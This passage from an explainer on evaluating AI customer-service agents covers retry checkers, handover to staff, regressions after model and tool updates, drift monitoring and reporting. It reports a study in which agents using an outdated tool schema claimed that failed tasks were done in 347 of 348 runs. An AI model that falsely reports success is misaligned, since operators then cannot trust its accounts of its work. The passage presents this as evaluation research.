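On the left, the first term counts good attempts that the checker accepts, and the second counts retries that succeed. The difference *d* − *f* is Youden's *J*, so the gain from a retry is proportional to the quality of the checker. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time:

| Checker | Failures flagged | Good attempts flagged | Success with one retry |
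|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Flags half of all attempts at random | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Model judge from the earlier example | 50% | 2% | 88% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The check has to come before the payment. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but an agent that always fails on discount codes gains nothing from trying again. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of attempts and solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts. Even a perfect checker could not have raised its success rate above 87.6% with three attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the limit would have been 98%.

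#### Handing over hard requests

Handing hard requests to staff raises the agent's pass rate even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose the agent gets 90% of 8,000 simple requests right and 40% of 2,000 hard ones, while staff get 95% of the hard ones right and need six minutes for each:

| | Agent handles everything | Staff handle hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's pass rate | 80% | 90% |
| Requests for staff | 0 | 2,000 |
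| Staff time | 0 hours | 200 hours |
| Customers served correctly | 8,000 | 9,100 |

The handover is worthwhile if 1,100 more correct results justify 200 hours of staff work. The rise from 80% to 90% isn't enough to decide this, because it leaves out those hours. hamel.dev recommends following each case until the customer's need is resolved, and recording the wait and whether staff received enough information.

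#### Gains at equal cost

Few experiments compare remedies using equal amounts of compute. Dylan and colleagues gave a single agent and a three-role team the same total number of model calls to search for better prompts. Improving the single agent's prompt raised its success rate on household tasks by 9.7 percentage points. It solved 20 tasks it had previously failed and failed seven it had previously solved (*p* = 0.021), while still making one model call per step. The team did not clearly outperform the single agent, and the search left its planner and critic prompts empty. On a shopping benchmark, prompt search did not improve even the single agent. The study used only one small model, so a stronger critic might justify the extra model calls.

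That experiment measured average success, which can rise without greater consistency. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) measured consistency on τ-bench using pass^5. Reformulating the agent's input scored higher than self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own errors. The evidence supports improving the prompt before adding more agents. It doesn't establish which remedy improves reliability most for a given budget, because the two methods may differ in cost even though both used GPT-4o.

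### When the model changes

A stronger model can fail on requests that its predecessor handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge search results. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct assessments wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct assessments wrong. If a new model raised the refund agent's success rate from 80% to 85% but failed on 6.7% of the requests the old one got right, 1,036 customers a day would newly get the right result and 536 would no longer get it. The engineers need several runs per task to distinguish such losses from ordinary variation between runs.

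Teams can't limit the retest after a model update to tasks that look risky. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of open-weight models. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain the new failures, and no single warning sign predicted them for every type of task.

These failures happen partly because engineers adapt instructions and harnesses to a particular model. Suppose the old model often skipped the policy check, so engineers added an instruction in capital letters to check the policy. A new model that follows instructions more closely might check it before every message and run out of turns. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it could delete many constraints that earlier models had needed.

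Experiments disagree on how well a harness carries over to other models. *VERSE* (2026) took ten harnesses developed for a small model and found an average gain close to zero when another model used them. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by between 3.8 and 23.3 points, though the held-out set had only 18 tasks. *VERSE* suggests a possible explanation, that fixes carry over if they address common tool errors but not if they address one model's habits. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that harnesses can even reverse the ranking of models, so the retailer should compare models in its own harness.

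Suppliers often decide when a model has to change. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) matched 5,139 code changes in public repositories to announced retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though some developers may have tested without saying so. About 8% of genuine migrations involved a silent failure, such as a dog-breed identifier that returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Many of these projects may not have been in active use, so companies with paying customers may prepare better.

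*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves its prompts to a new model. Engineers run migration tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until all the tests pass. They then run the regression tests. Tursio says this shortened a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. The retailer should add a final run on held-out tasks, because the engineers will have tuned the prompts on the other tasks. It should keep its model judge unchanged during the comparison and remeasure the judge's error rates whenever the judge's model changes.

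### When a tool changes

A change to a tool can also make agents fail without an error message. Xu and colleagues tested six models on simulated calendar, task-list and mail services. In one case, the calendar renamed its participant field from "attendees" to "guests". Agents that had used the old version kept writing "attendees", even though the current tool definition listed "guests". The calendar accepted their requests, ignored the unknown field and saved the events without participants.

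| Agent's earlier experience | Success when the documentation omits what values mean |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| With the current version | 100% |
| With the old version | 23% |

With complete documentation, inexperienced agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done. Xu and colleagues designed the services to accept outdated requests silently, so the results don't show how often services change in this way in practice.

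Anthropic advises starting every test run from a clean environment, which stops one run from affecting another but also removes the memory that causes this failure. If the refund agent keeps notes between conversations, the engineers should load a copy of those notes before each run and reset it afterwards. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) likewise recommends testing a new model with the old memory store.

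Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Making them check the stored result after each change helped more, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. For refunds, ordinary code could read back the recipient and amount without a model call.

### Watching for drift in live traffic

Pre-release tests can miss a gradual decline. In March and April 2026, three product changes made Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code worse. Anthropic says that at first user reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from customers, one fault appeared only in old sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic responded by running broader tests for each model, releasing changes gradually and having more staff use the public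 version.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 87%, the retailer needs to grade about 1,770 requests before the change and as many after it. It can also run the same regression tasks every day as a faster check. If that score falls, the agent or its model has probably changed. If only live results fall, the engineers should look for new kinds of request or a changed tool that the test copy doesn't include.

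hamel.dev suggests investigating when the lower end of a live metric's confidence interval crosses a threshold. With a true success rate of 90%, a threshold of 85% and 200 graded requests a week, this would cause a false alarm in about a third of weeks. With 1,000 requests, false alarms would be very rare.

### A short report for decision-makers

hamel.dev finds that dashboards leave readers to work out what matters, and prefers a short explanation of what changed, why, and what should happen next. A one-page report can combine this with the information needed to judge each number. Each headline figure should come with a counter-metric, which would get worse if the team improved the headline at the customer's expense.

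Suppose the engineers have fixed the card and deadline errors, and staff still approve every refund:

| Headline number | 95% interval | Grader and its errors | Exclusions | Counter-metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions: 18 of 600 random requests (3.0%) | 1.8% to 4.7% | Experts caught 90 of 100 planted errors, and a second expert confirmed all 18 | Requests handed to staff | Handover rate: 28% |
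| Held-out tasks passed: 170 of 200 (85%) | 79% to 90% | Code; staff rejected 3 of 60 passes and overturned 1 of 30 fails | Five tasks with faulty answers | Regression tasks newly failing: 2 of 300 |
| Refunds proposed to a stranger: 0 of 30,000 | Up to 0.01% | Code caught 50 of 50 planted errors | 400 gift returns with no recipient on record | Valid refunds blocked: 0.3% |
| Requests finished without handover: 72% of 280,000 | 71.8% to 72.2% | Software log, which doesn't measure quality | None | Repeat contact within 72 hours: 11% |

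The most precise number, 72%, doesn't measure whether the agent was right. The limit of 0.01% for refunds to strangers holds only if such failures don't come in clusters, and it doesn't cover gift returns. Because experts miss about a tenth of errors, the true rate of wrong decisions is probably nearer 3.3%.

The previous version got 30 of 600 requests wrong. The error rate fell from 5% to 3%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from 0.2 points worse to 4.2 points better, so the live sample alone doesn't establish an improvement. If the retailer accepts at most 2% wrong decisions, it should keep staff approval for now. The engineers should work next on the choice of order, which caused 12 of the 18 remaining errors. If they bring the observed error rate down to 1%, the experts will need to grade about 800 requests before the whole 95% interval falls below 2%.
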